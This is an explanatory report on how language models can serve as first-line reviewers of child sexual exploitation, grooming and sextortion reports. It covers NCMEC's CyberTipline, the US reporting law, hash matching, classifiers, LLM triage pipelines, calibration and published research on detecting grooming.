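# Language models as first-line reviewers of child exploitation, grooming and sextortion reports

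## How reports of child sexual exploitation are made and who reads them

Online services, members of the public and victims report suspected sexual exploitation of children to clearinghouses, which sort the reports and pass them to the police. The clearinghouse in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that opened its CyberTipline in 1998. American online services have users all over the world, so NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. Most reports concern child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images, video or other depictions of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. A growing number concern grooming, which is building a relationship with a child in order to abuse them sexually, and sextortion, which is threatening to spread someone's sexual images to get money, more images or sexual acts.

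NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and a single American detective may have 2,000 a year to work through. With so many reports, the first reader, or first-line reviewer, decides whether a person will look at a report and how soon. Moderators, analysts and police officers have done this work with help from software that recognises known images. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions about a passage, are now candidates for the job.

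### From a flagged item to a CyberTip

A report usually begins at a provider, an online service such as a social network, email host or chatbot company. Software flags something a user has uploaded, or another user complains about a message or account. A moderator may then review the item, though many providers let software file the report without human review.

Providers send reports, called CyberTips, to NCMEC through a programming interface connected to their own systems or through a web form. Members of the public can use a separate form or a telephone line. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21,181,300 reports from providers and 170,193 from the public. More than 5,700 reports came directly from victims. Just over 300 companies sent reports that year, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the reports.

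CyberTips vary a great deal in what they contain. A provider must enter the type of incident and its date and time, but everything else is optional, including the user's name and e-mail address, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the files and the surrounding chat. The provider can also mark a file as a potential meme, as AI-generated, or as viewed by the company. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 people at providers, NCMEC, police forces and elsewhere, shows why the "viewed" box matters. If the provider leaves it blank, court rulings on searches without a warrant keep NCMEC from opening the file, and police will generally want a warrant before they open it.

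A provider's first-line reviewer has wider powers than anyone later in the reporting process. If it decides that an item shows no apparent offence, the provider files no CyberTip and nobody outside the company learns of the item. It can also report the item, choose how much context to send, and flag the report as urgent. Providers lean towards reporting. Grossman and colleagues give the example of an explicit image of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. A provider that doesn't report such an image may have broken the law if the person turns out to be a minor, but it faces little consequence for an unnecessary report.

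### The duty to report

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code requires a provider to report "as soon as reasonably possible" once it has "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of the federal laws on CSAM. The provider has "sole discretion" over which details to include. Most of the section's present wording comes from the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018*.

The section expressly imposes no duty on providers to search, screen or scan. Congress left searching voluntary because the Fourth Amendment bars the government from unreasonable searches, and a company that searches because the government compels it legally becomes the government's agent. A court could then throw out whatever the company found. Courts have repeatedly accepted that providers scan for their own business reasons. Because scanning is voluntary, the number of reports a provider sends is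 a poor guide to how much abuse takes place on its service. In 2023, for example, Facebook sent 17.8 million reports and Apple sent 267.

Providers have had to report grooming only since 2024, when the U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*, or REPORT Act, extended their reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of a minor into sexual activity. The Act also requires providers to keep the contents of a report for one year, up from 90 days. It raised the maximum fine for a first wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

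Providers' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), and enticement reports of all kinds rose 158% between 2024 and 2025. NCMEC attributes much of this to the new duty, so the increase is not a reliable measure of how much the crimes themselves grew. It still means much more reading, because software can check an image against a list, but enticement mostly happens through written messages. Neither Act settles whether a model's score gives a provider "actual knowledge" before a person has reviewed the material.

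### Sorting at the clearinghouse

At NCMEC, software first compares the attached files with those staff have already labelled. Analysts view the unfamiliar files that they may lawfully open and label them by content type, the children's estimated age range, and details such as violence or the presence of infants. They labelled 14.6 million files in 2025. NCMEC also tries to work out where the offender or the child is, sometimes by searching public sources by hand, and checks for earlier reports about the same account.

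NCMEC then labels each report a "referral" or "informational". A referral has enough information for police to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. An informational report has too little, or contains an image that people have shared many times, often in outrage or as a bad joke. NCMEC separately escalates reports that are urgent or involve a child in imminent danger. It escalated more than 53,000 in 2025, about one report in 400. Some of these began with a flag from the provider, which NCMEC can overrule, and others with internal alerts or staff reading the chats.

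Section 2258A requires NCMEC to make every report available to at least one police agency, so a first-line reviewer there, human or machine, can label, rank and escalate reports but cannot close them. Labelling a report informational can still have nearly the same effect as closing it, because some police agencies have opted not to receive informational reports, according to NCMEC's policy brief *Briefly*.

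Until recently, it would have been hard to use a commercial language model to review these reports. Grossman and colleagues found in early 2024 that NCMEC could not keep CyberTipline files on commercial cloud services, because the providers had no legal protection for holding CSAM. The REPORT Act gave vendors under contract to NCMEC limited immunity. In return, they must encrypt the material, minimize the number of employees with access and undergo an independent security audit every year.

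### The police queue

About 77% of the 2025 reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States, and those go to police abroad. Domestic reports go mainly to 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional bodies that support local police. A task force reads a report and then investigates it, hands it to a local force or decides not to pursue it. FOX 13's *Utah received more than 11,000 child sex abuse tips in 2025* (2026) reports that just over 230 officers across 96 agencies cover the whole state.

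Each task force sets its own policy for triage, the ordering of reports by urgency. Officers told Grossman and colleagues that they prioritise reports that name people they recognise, such as registered sex offenders, or people in positions of trust, such as teachers. Many reports, however, contain no real name.

More staff would not fully solve this. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one image, and only one of those people may be abusing a child. Grossman and colleagues found nothing in such reports that would show an officer which to open first. A language model reading the same few lines would do no better unless it also had access to other records. Police can close a report, but a closed CyberTip stays on file, and a later report about the same account may bring it back to someone's attention.

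### What the totals count

The 21.3 million reports made in 2025 contained 61.8 million files: 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million others. About 1.4 million reports were classed as online enticement, the category that includes grooming, and more than 80,000 of those concerned sextortion. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion, in which the offender demands money, up from about 36,000 in 2024.

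These figures count reports, not victims or separate offences. NCMEC cautions in *Data Insights* that they are not a proxy for the number of children abused or cases police open. One offender can account for hundreds of reports, because some providers file a new report for every attempted upload. The Belgian federal police received more than 500 reports about one person within five months.

One company's reporting practices can also change the total by millions. In 2025, Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million reports about suspected CSAM in data for training AI systems. None of them had usable information about an offender or a victim. In 2024, NCMEC and Meta agreed to bundle certain informational reports, which contributed to the drop in reports from 36.2 million in 2023.

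NCMEC lists more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports for 2025. Together these come to more than 23.3 million, two million more than the number of reports it received. NCMEC does not explain the difference. Double counting is a plausible cause, since some reports go to agencies in more than one country, but this is a guess.

### Hash matching, classifiers and language models

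Hash matching is the common way to find CSAM. A program reduces a file to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes from files that people have already judged to be abuse material. The comparison doesn't require a copy of the original image. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 changes if anything in the file changes, so it finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA captures the visible pattern of the picture, so a compressed copy yields a similar hash. Two perceptual hashes match if the distance between them is small enough. Providers that use PDQ, Meta's open-source perceptual hash, can lower the maximum distance to reduce mistaken matches or raise it to miss fewer copies.

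Hash matching relies on human judgement. NCMEC's analysts review an item at least three times before they add its hash to the shared list, which held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025 and went to 78 providers. The method works well because the same material circulates for years. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that providers sent in 2025 were unique, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. Hash matching misses novel material, which no one has reviewed before. This gap is serious because a new image may well mean that the abuse is ongoing.

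Classifiers do some of the screening. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely an item is to belong to one fixed category, such as child sexual abuse material. It can flag an image that no one has ever reviewed, and some of the larger providers run their own. It gives a score without reasons. Someone has to choose the score above which an item goes to a person, and if the category changes, the classifier needs new examples.

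A language model works from written instructions. Given a policy and the text of a report, it can judge whether a conversation fits the policy, point to the deciding passage, translate, and pull out names, places and threats. A provider can change the category by rewriting the policy. The model can misread slang or a joke, assert something that the report does not contain, and give different answers when the same facts are worded differently. It cannot replace a fingerprint for recognising a known image, and it cannot tell from a chat alone whether a user who claims to be fifteen is fifteen.

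### Missed cases and false alarms

Each of these tools misses some real cases by closing them or ranking them too low, and raises some false alarms by escalating innocent or unusable items.

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 20 are real cases of the kind the reviewer is looking for. The base rate, the share of reports that are real cases, is 2%. A model escalates 60 reports, 16 of them real. Its recall, the share of real cases it escalates, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of escalated reports that are real cases, is 16 out of 60, or about 27%. The other 44 escalated reports are false alarms. The 4 missed cases are among the 940 reports in the closed queue, and people read reports from that queue only when they sample it.

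Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because a system that closed all 1,000 reports would be right 98% of the time and miss every child. Precision is easy to measure because people review the reports the model escalates, but recall is much harder because it depends on cases nobody has seen. Even the base rate is uncertain. Estimates of the share of American reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%, but Grossman and colleagues point out that no one knows how many would lead police to someone who is physically abusing a child if they investigated every report.

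### Why conversations resist fingerprints

Hash matching finds copies of material that analysts have already reviewed, so it is poorly suited to grooming chats, which seldom repeat word for word. A different wording produces a different hash even when the meaning is the same. A list of forbidden sentences would not help much either, because whether a sentence is a warning sign depends on who is writing, how old the other person is and what came before. For example, a question about a child's school or bedtime is harmless from a cousin but alarming from a stranger who has already asked for photographs.

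Sextortion follows more of a pattern. Grossman and colleagues heard of offenders in Nigeria who repeated similar tactics under unique usernames and e-mail addresses. Comparing account details for exact matches would not link these reports, but a reader who saw them side by side probably would. Matching image hashes does not help at first either, because the victim has usually just taken the images and their hashes are not on any list. NCMEC's Take It Down service, which received more than 130,000 requests in 2025, lets people add hashes of images of themselves taken before they turned 18, but people who use it already know that their images may be circulating.

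The CyberTip form is a further obstacle. In early 2024 it had no structured format for chats, so a provider either pasted the conversation into a free-text field or attached it as a file. As with an attached image, NCMEC cannot open an attached chat unless the provider has marked it as viewed.

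## What a language model does with a report, step by step

A language model that reviews reports is part of a larger system that collects the material, gives the model its instructions, reads its answer and sends the report on. Most of that system is ordinary software. The system can fail even when the model makes no mistake, and some of the most useful safeguards are also outside the model.

In an invented example, a boy presses the report button on a social network at 7:10 on a Friday evening and picks "someone is threatening me" from the menu. Over two days, someone using an account with a girl's name has befriended him, talked him into sending a private picture and then demanded $300, threatening to send the picture to everyone who follows him. The boy has replied that he has no money left and "can't do this any more", and the person has given him until nine o'clock to pay.

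### Gathering the material

The message the boy flagged reads "you have until 9". By itself, it could come from a friend who wants an answer about a party, so software has to fetch the surrounding conversation, the details of both accounts, any files and any earlier reports before the model reads anything.

Coop, a free review console from the nonprofit ROOST, is one example. ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting* lists four routes into its child-safety queue: a hash match, a high score from Google's classifier for previously unseen images, a user report that gives child abuse as the reason, and a moderator's decision to pass a case on. Coop then finds the user behind the item, checks whether that user already has an open case, and gathers all the media ever linked to the account into a single case. The reviewer can therefore assess the user's files together, and NCMEC receives one CyberTip rather than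 one for each file. Before filing, Coop queries the provider's systems for e-mail addresses, screen names and IP addresses. If the provider has not built this connection, the report includes little more than a user ID.

Providers disagree about how much conversation to include. In April 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, asked eight companies about the quality of their CyberTips. Meta (2026) replied that its text-based reports now contain at least 30 messages, to catch any point where a child mentions their age. Roblox (2026), the gaming platform, replied that unexplained extra material may overload police, and that it might move such material to a separate attachment marked "informational". The trade-off is similar for a model, because a longer chat is more likely to contain the decisive line but also gives the model more chances to confuse who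 wrote what.

In the invented case, the software collects 34 messages, both profiles and two earlier reports about the same account, which is nine days old. Separate image tools check the picture and find no hash match because the boy took it yesterday.

### Putting the policy before the model

The model needs a written policy as well as the material. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models for this kind of work, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. Each takes a policy and the content to judge, and returns a decision with its reasoning (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

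OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy prompt in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and a few short borderline examples. In early tests, 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) worked best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy slightly. OpenAI also advises writers to avoid words such as "generally", to state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and to give the model a way to pass unclear cases to a person.

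For the boy's report, the policy could borrow from NCMEC's online enticement category, which includes blackmailing a child for sexual or financial motives. The policy's examples should include innocent cases, such as a news story about sextortion. A girl who asks how to help a friend deal with a blackmailer is a harder case. She has broken no rule, and her message would be closed if the model returned only "no violation". A triage policy therefore has to cover both rule violations and signs that a child may need help.

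Reusing a policy template written for another kind of abuse can do harm in child safety. OpenAI's sample spam policy tells the model to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear. That is reasonable for spam, but in a child-safety policy it would move the vaguest reports down the queue, and a frightened child may well write a vague report.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change a model's answer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. Before adopting a new wording, a provider can run the old and new versions on the same past reports and have people read the cases where the answers differ.

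### Extracting the facts

The model next turns the conversation into a short list of facts that software can sort and a person can check. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that CyberTips set out who was involved, what happened, where and when, along with any clear signs of imminent harm. For the invented report, the list might look like this.

| Fact | Model's entry | Source |
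|---|---|---|
| Age of the threatened user | 15 | Message 6, his own statement |
| Threat | To send a private picture to his followers | Message 22 |
| Demand | $300 | Message 23 |
| Deadline | 9 p.m. today | Message 34 |
| Planned meeting | None found | All messages |
| Risk of self-harm | Possible | Message 33 |
| His location | A named school | His profile |
| Suspect's location | The same town | Message 29 |

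The last column lets a reviewer check each entry in seconds. The final entry is wrong because the model mistook a threat for a clue to where the suspect lives. In message 29, the suspect names the boy's school to frighten him. IP records would be a better source for the suspect's location, and a carefully designed system takes such facts from the provider's records whenever it can. Ordinary code should also calculate the time left before the deadline, because a model can make mistakes with time zones and simple sums.

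The source of an age matters to the police. Meta sometimes reports a conversation because its software estimates that a user who claims to be an adult is a child. Officers told Meta that these reports did not explain the estimate well enough for a court to let them request records. Meta rewrote the explanation and began to include profile text. In December 2025, it added a label for cases in which only the software's estimate suggests that a child is involved. A model's output should also have one field for the age a user states and another for any estimate. It helps to record whether the suspect knew the child's age, since an investigator will probably ask. Here the boy gave his age in message 6, well before the threat.

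### Category, urgency and reasons

The model then gives the report a category, an urgency score and a short explanation. It categorizes the boy's report as online enticement, rates its urgency 9 out of 10, and explains that someone is threatening to expose a 15-year-old unless he pays tonight, and that the boy may be at risk of harming himself.

Urgency and confidence need separate fields. A report with a 40% chance that a child is about to meet an offender should reach a reviewer long before one that almost certainly concerns a widely shared meme from two years ago. Sorting by confidence alone would put the meme first.

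OpenAI advises developers to ask the model for the numbers of the rules that apply and one or two sentences explaining why, and reports that asking for an explanation makes the model reason more carefully. But Kath and colleagues cite tests in which models' explanations of abusive language contained vague claims, cultural assumptions and errors of reasoning. A reviewer pressed for time may trust a fluent explanation too readily, so it is more useful for an explanation to refer to particular messages than to be well written.

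### Routing, and rules that override the model

Software reads the model's output and sends the report to a person immediately, puts it in the ordinary queue, or closes it. A crude comment from an account the child has already blocked might go to the ordinary queue. A complaint about a rude remark in a game, with no threat or sexual content, might be closed.

A few fixed rules should send a report straight to a person, whatever its score, if it contains a deadline within the next day, a planned meeting, a hint of self-harm or a sign that the child lives with the suspect. These rules should only be able to raise a report's priority. A rule about deadlines does nothing if the model fails to extract the deadline, so the rules also need a backup. A plain word search of the original text is crude, but it can catch some of what the model misses because it fails in different ways.

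Broad rules can mark too many reports as urgent. According to Meta's letter to Grassley, NCMEC asked Meta to limit its urgent flags about suicide to the most pressing cases, because the urgent queue has to stay small enough for people to handle.

Meta's letter also describes a routing failure that a better model would not have prevented, because the category had already been chosen correctly. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a lower-priority category for sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, and agreed that these reports should not go straight to the regional task forces. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway until Meta discovered it in January 2026. Meta states that fixing the error alone cut the number of reports without CSAM reaching the task forces by about 45%.

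The boy's report triggers two rules and reaches a reviewer at 7:12. She reads messages 6, 22, 33 and 34, deletes the mistaken location and files a CyberTip marked high priority. She also calls the emergency services, because a CyberTip may not reach a local officer by nine. Meta calls them too when it believes someone is at imminent risk, whether or not it has filed a CyberTip.

### Feedback from reviewers

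The reviewer's decisions are useful beyond this case. Her deletion of the location becomes an example for the policy, and her agreement on the category becomes a labelled case for testing. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, its internal counterpart to gpt-oss-safeguard, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. Roblox's Sentinel system looks for early signs of child endangerment in chats. Analysts investigate the cases it flags, and Roblox uses their decisions to update Sentinel's examples and training data (Roblox, 2025).

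Reviewers mostly see the reports the system sends them, so if the model wrongly closes reports written in unfamiliar slang, nobody corrects it, and the next version learns from data without those cases. Reviewing random samples of closed reports is the only regular way to correct such mistakes. Reviewers' own mistakes also enter the training data, so a second reviewer needs to check the cases used for testing.

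### Filters, votes and abstention

Running a language model on everything is slow and takes a lot of computing power, so providers often filter content first with a classifier that needs less. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to find content about biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then assesses only the content they flag. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

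The filter greatly reduces the number of conversations the language model reads, but the model cannot recover any case the filter drops. Suppose a provider scans a million conversations, of which 1,000 are real cases. The filter passes 95% of the real cases and 2% of the innocent conversations, so the language model reads 950 real cases and 19,980 innocent conversations, about one in 48 of all those scanned. If the model then escalates 90% of the real cases and 5% of the innocent conversations, human reviewers receive 855 real cases and 999 false alarms. The system misses 145 real cases, 50 at the filter and 95 at the language model. Its overall recall is the product of the two stages' recall rates, 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

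A filter suits this kind of scanning but is a poor choice for the boy's report. There are far fewer user reports than conversations, and a person who asks for help has already given evidence that something is wrong. A provider can therefore have the language model read every report.

A single classifier may be the better tool where good labelled examples exist. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Another option is a rules engine that handles clear cases and calls the model only for ambiguous ones. ROOST's Osprey works this way, and it logs which rule called the model, which policy category the model returned and why.

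A system can also combine several models' answers by majority vote. Suppose three models each catch 90% of real cases and wrongly flag 5% of innocent ones. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would catch 97.2% of real cases and flag only 0.7% of innocent ones. Escalating every report that at least one model flagged would catch 99.9% of real cases but flag 14.3% of innocent ones. Running three models costs about three times as much as running one.

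Real models' mistakes are not independent. Models trained on similar text are likely to miss the same slang, and if they all made identical mistakes, voting would add nothing. Kath and colleagues describe an example of voting from another field, in which three models labelled 48,330 items for media bias. Classifiers trained on those labels performed about as well as ones trained on experts' labels. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the models' errors would overlap on reports of child exploitation. Disagreement between models is still a useful sign that a person should look at the report.

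This is one form of abstention, in which the system passes the report to a person instead of deciding. Suppose the software had failed to fetch the boy's conversation, leaving the model with only "you have until 9". The right answer would be "unclear", and the next step would be to fetch more of the chat or ask a person to read it. A system that had to choose between "violation" and "no violation" would probably close the report. But abstention takes reviewers' time, and a model that abstains on half of all reports does little triage.

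### Calibrating the model's confidence

Abstention only works if the model's confidence reflects how often it is right. OpenAI's sample output for gpt-oss-safeguard includes a confidence field set to "high". The model generates this word the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing guarantees that answers marked "high" are right 95% of the time, or even 70%. Asking for a number instead doesn't solve this. Developers can also use the probability the model assigns to its answer, or run it several times and count how often the answers agree, but they have to check these figures against real outcomes too.

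A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. For example, about 80% of the reports it gives an 80% chance of being real should be real. To measure this, a provider takes a sample of reports that people have judged without seeing the model's answer, groups them by the model's stated probability, and compares that probability with the share of each group that people judged real. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 reports.

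| Average stated probability | Reports | Real cases | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 140 | 70% | 25 points |
| 70% | 300 | 120 | 40% | 30 points |
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 4% | 6 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of reports in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 6, or 17 percentage points. This model is badly overconfident. The provider can correct this by fitting a curve that maps stated probabilities to actual ones, so that the software treats "95%" as 70%, and then test the correction on fresh reports.

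A well-calibrated model can still be useless for triage. In this sample, 280 of the 1,000 reports are real, so a model that gave every report a 28% chance would have no calibration error but couldn't tell real reports from the rest. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a real case as 1 and any other as 0, and lower is better. The model that always gives 28% scores 0.202, and the overconfident one scores 0.175 if it gives every report in a group the same probability. Good calibration doesn't prevent missed cases either. The bottom row of the table contains 20 real reports, and the threshold for closing reports has to be decided separately.

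A model calibrated on test data can also be miscalibrated in real use. Suppose half the reports in the test set are real, and the model gives one report an 80% chance of being real. The evidence in that report has raised the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. In a live queue where only 2% of reports are real, the same evidence would raise the odds from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 7.5%. The calibration sample therefore has to resemble the live queue, including the reports the model would close. A provider should also check calibration separately for each language and type of offence, because a good average can hide a bad result for one of them.

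A provider needs to recalibrate when it changes models. Kath and colleagues cite research in which some language models consistently flagged too little abusive content, while others, trained to be cautious, flagged too much. A threshold chosen for a model that flags too little would overwhelm reviewers if the provider switched to one that flags too much.

### What companies and police disclose

Meta has disclosed the most about its plans. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) states that people make the final decision on informing the police when the law requires it. Meta's newsroom announcement that month promised only that people would "continue to play a key role" in such reports (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta compares each system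 with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it consistently does better than the current methods.

The results Meta published with these plans are for other kinds of harm, which differ from child abuse in their base rates, their language and the consequences of a mistake. One system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%.

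The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had already replaced half of human review requests at Meta, according to a summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to have AI handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year, though OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) gives the target as more than 90%. In internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Heise online doesn't name the content types, so it is unclear from these figures whether a model now reads child exploitation reports first.

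Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, and it recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Some employees say the rollout is too fast. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one insider complained of too little oversight and said the models still remove or hide harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism.

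OpenAI supplies these models and must also report abuse itself. It sent 126,597 CyberTips in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. It finds abuse with hash matching, a classifier from the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and its own models. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that human experts review material only after a classifier flags it, so they don't see what the classifiers miss. OpenAI recommends that AI systems rank cases by the risk of imminent harm and that people review them before the provider reports. Amazon has since added such a review for material found on the public web, after human reviewers judged 99.6% of the 1.1 million reports from its AI division to be false positives, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

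Discord, the chat service, has gone furthest towards automation, but only for known material. Discord (2026) told Grassley that its software removes the file, acts against the account and files the CyberTip without human involvement. This process relies on hashes that Discord's own experts or trusted sources such as NCMEC have validated. For other material, reviewers choose which attachments to report.

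Roblox's Sentinel is closer to the problem of grooming. According to ROOST, it adds up scores across a user's recent messages instead of judging each one alone, and its latest version shows reviewers why it flagged a case. InfoQ (2025) reports that Roblox tuned it for recall at the expense of precision, so a human expert has to screen every case. Sentinel led to about 1,200 reports in the first half of 2025, according to The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025), a small part of the more than 65,000 CyberTips Roblox sent that year. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes an industry hackathon where participants tested a similar division of labour with OpenAI's tools, using a fast classifier and then gpt-oss-safeguard to detect grooming.

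TikTok's published figures cover all types of content. Its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the second half of 2025 without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. The second figure measures precision, so it can't be used to tell how much violating content the systems missed.

Google uses AI to add information to CyberTips. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) reports that over 30 days Google's classifiers tagged about 50,000 files as likely AI-generated, and that about 11% of its 53,000 CyberTips contained at least one such file. The tag is meant to help investigators find cases with real children in immediate danger, and Google does not present it as a final determination. Google also translates CyberTips automatically for police in some countries. In Thailand, 43 translated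 reports helped officers identify 47 victims in 2026.

NCMEC discloses less about its own tools. Shehan (2026), speaking for NCMEC, told senators that the organization uses AI and image matching to help find leads in large volumes of data. NCMEC says that trained analysts review reports.

Police forces have reason to prefer models they can run themselves, because case files are sensitive and sharing CSAM is illegal. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, so a regional unit could run it. OpenAI tested it on general moderation data and chatbot queries, so a unit would have to test it on its own reports. The Internet Crimes Against Children task force in Wyoming already uses open-source models, together with Google's image classifier, to sort CyberTips and digital evidence as they arrive. Its commander told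 Google that this helps find the most useful intelligence and speeds up investigations, but Google gives no figures for missed cases or false alarms there. In Costa Rica, Google expects a pilot with the judicial police to cut forensic analysis time by 80% to 90%.

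## How well models recognise grooming and sextortion in conversations

For more than a decade, computer scientists have tested how well software recognises grooming, mostly using chats in which an adult pretended to be the child. The best models now make almost no mistakes on those chats. Fewer tests use other conversations, their results are less reassuring, and almost none cover sextortion.

### A pattern spread over many messages

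Grooming is hard to recognise from a single message. Ringenberg, Seigfried-Spellar and Rayz (2021), in *Implications of Using Internet Sting Corpora to Approximate Underage Victims*, compared 60 chats between convicted offenders and either children or adult decoys, and noticed that many lines would look innocuous out of context. For example, an offender's request for a photograph may seem like a normal thing to ask a new acquaintance online. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus, in *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children’s and groomers’ talk*, similarly note that grooming as a whole can resemble harmless talk because it is deceptive.

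The model therefore has to infer how old the two people are, how they know each other and what one of them wants, and the messages may never contain enough information to tell. *Enhanced online grooming detection employing context determination and message-level analysis* proposes combining evidence that an adult is talking to a child with other signs, such as sexual language.

The stage of the conversation matters too. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, use a theory in which offenders begin by exchanging personal information, then introduce sexual topics, and finally try to arrange physical contact. The first stage is so similar to ordinary conversation that An and colleagues don't count it as risky.

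Sextortion may look like flirting between teenagers at first, but the threat that follows needs little interpretation. It should therefore be fairly easy for a model to recognise after the threat and close to impossible before it, though this is a guess based on the nature of the crime, not a test result.

### Finished chats, live chats and accounts

A model reviewing a reported chat can read the whole conversation before deciding. Software that monitors live chats has to decide after every message whether to raise an alarm. If it waits for more evidence, the child may already be meeting the offender by the time it raises one.

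An and colleagues score early warning by multiplying accuracy by speed. They measure accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Speed is 1 minus the median penalty for lateness across the grooming chats that the system catches, so missed chats lower the score only through F1. The penalty for a warning at turn *l* (a turn is one message) is −1 + 2/(1 + e^(−p(l−1))), where *p* sets how fast the penalty grows. It is 0 for a warning after the first turn and nearly 1 for a very late one. A system with an F1 of 0.8 and a median penalty of 0.5 therefore scores 0.4.

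Older systems learned from labels on whole chats. Every part of a grooming chat was labelled as grooming, even the small talk, so the systems learned to flag small talk. An and colleagues instead trained a model on labels for individual turns, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. The model earned more for an early alarm at a risky turn and lost points for an alarm at a harmless one. If it raised no alarm during a chat, it gained a full point if the chat was ordinary and lost a full point if the chat was grooming. The method beat earlier ones on the researchers' own measure.

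Their test data show how hard it is to judge such systems. The test set holds only 69 grooming chats, so a system that caught 62 of them would have a measured recall of 90%, but its true recall could be from about 80% to 95%. Those chats average 2,050 turns, while the 11,733 ordinary ones average 36, because the dataset's makers cut ordinary conversations into segments. Software that monitors live chats can raise a false alarm at every turn. If the chance were one in a thousand each time, and the turns were independent, it would wrongly flag about 3.5% of 36-turn chats and 87% of 2,050-turn chats. The false-alarm rate measured on the short chats would then be far too low for long, innocent ones, such as those between school friends who message each other all year.

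A provider may also want to judge an author, meaning everything one account has written, because it suspends and reports accounts. Unlike a verdict on a conversation, a verdict on an author settles who the offender is, and it can draw on several short chats with different children, none of which is alarming alone.

### Decoy chats and the PAN 2012 task

Most of this research goes back to one American group, Perverted Justice. Its adult volunteers posed as children online, worked with the police and published the transcripts after a conviction. More than 600 transcripts became available this way, and researchers could use them without handling the messages of a real child. (Why real chats are so hard to obtain is largely a legal question, which a later section covers.)

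In 2012, PAN, which runs text analysis competitions, used these transcripts for a contest to identify sexual predators in chat logs. It mixed them with ordinary chats and with sexual conversations from Omegle, a site that connected strangers, so that a program couldn't succeed just by detecting sexual content. Only about 3% of the conversations include a groomer. Researchers still use the dataset, usually called PAN12, to compare methods.

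In *Fine-Tuning Llama 2 Large Language Models for Detecting Online Sexual Predatory Chats*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2024) trained the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to detect predatory chats. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. On a test set of 1,698 predatory and 20,024 other conversations, the model had an accuracy of 1.00 after rounding and an F1 of 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best combination of 16 earlier models. They also report an F0.5 of 0.98, but F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall, and a first-line reviewer of child-safety reports would normally want the reverse.

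The model read at most 128 tokens of each conversation, roughly a hundred words, which is too little to show weeks of gradual manipulation. It more likely learned that the decoy chats sound different from the rest of the dataset, a difference that may not exist on a real service.

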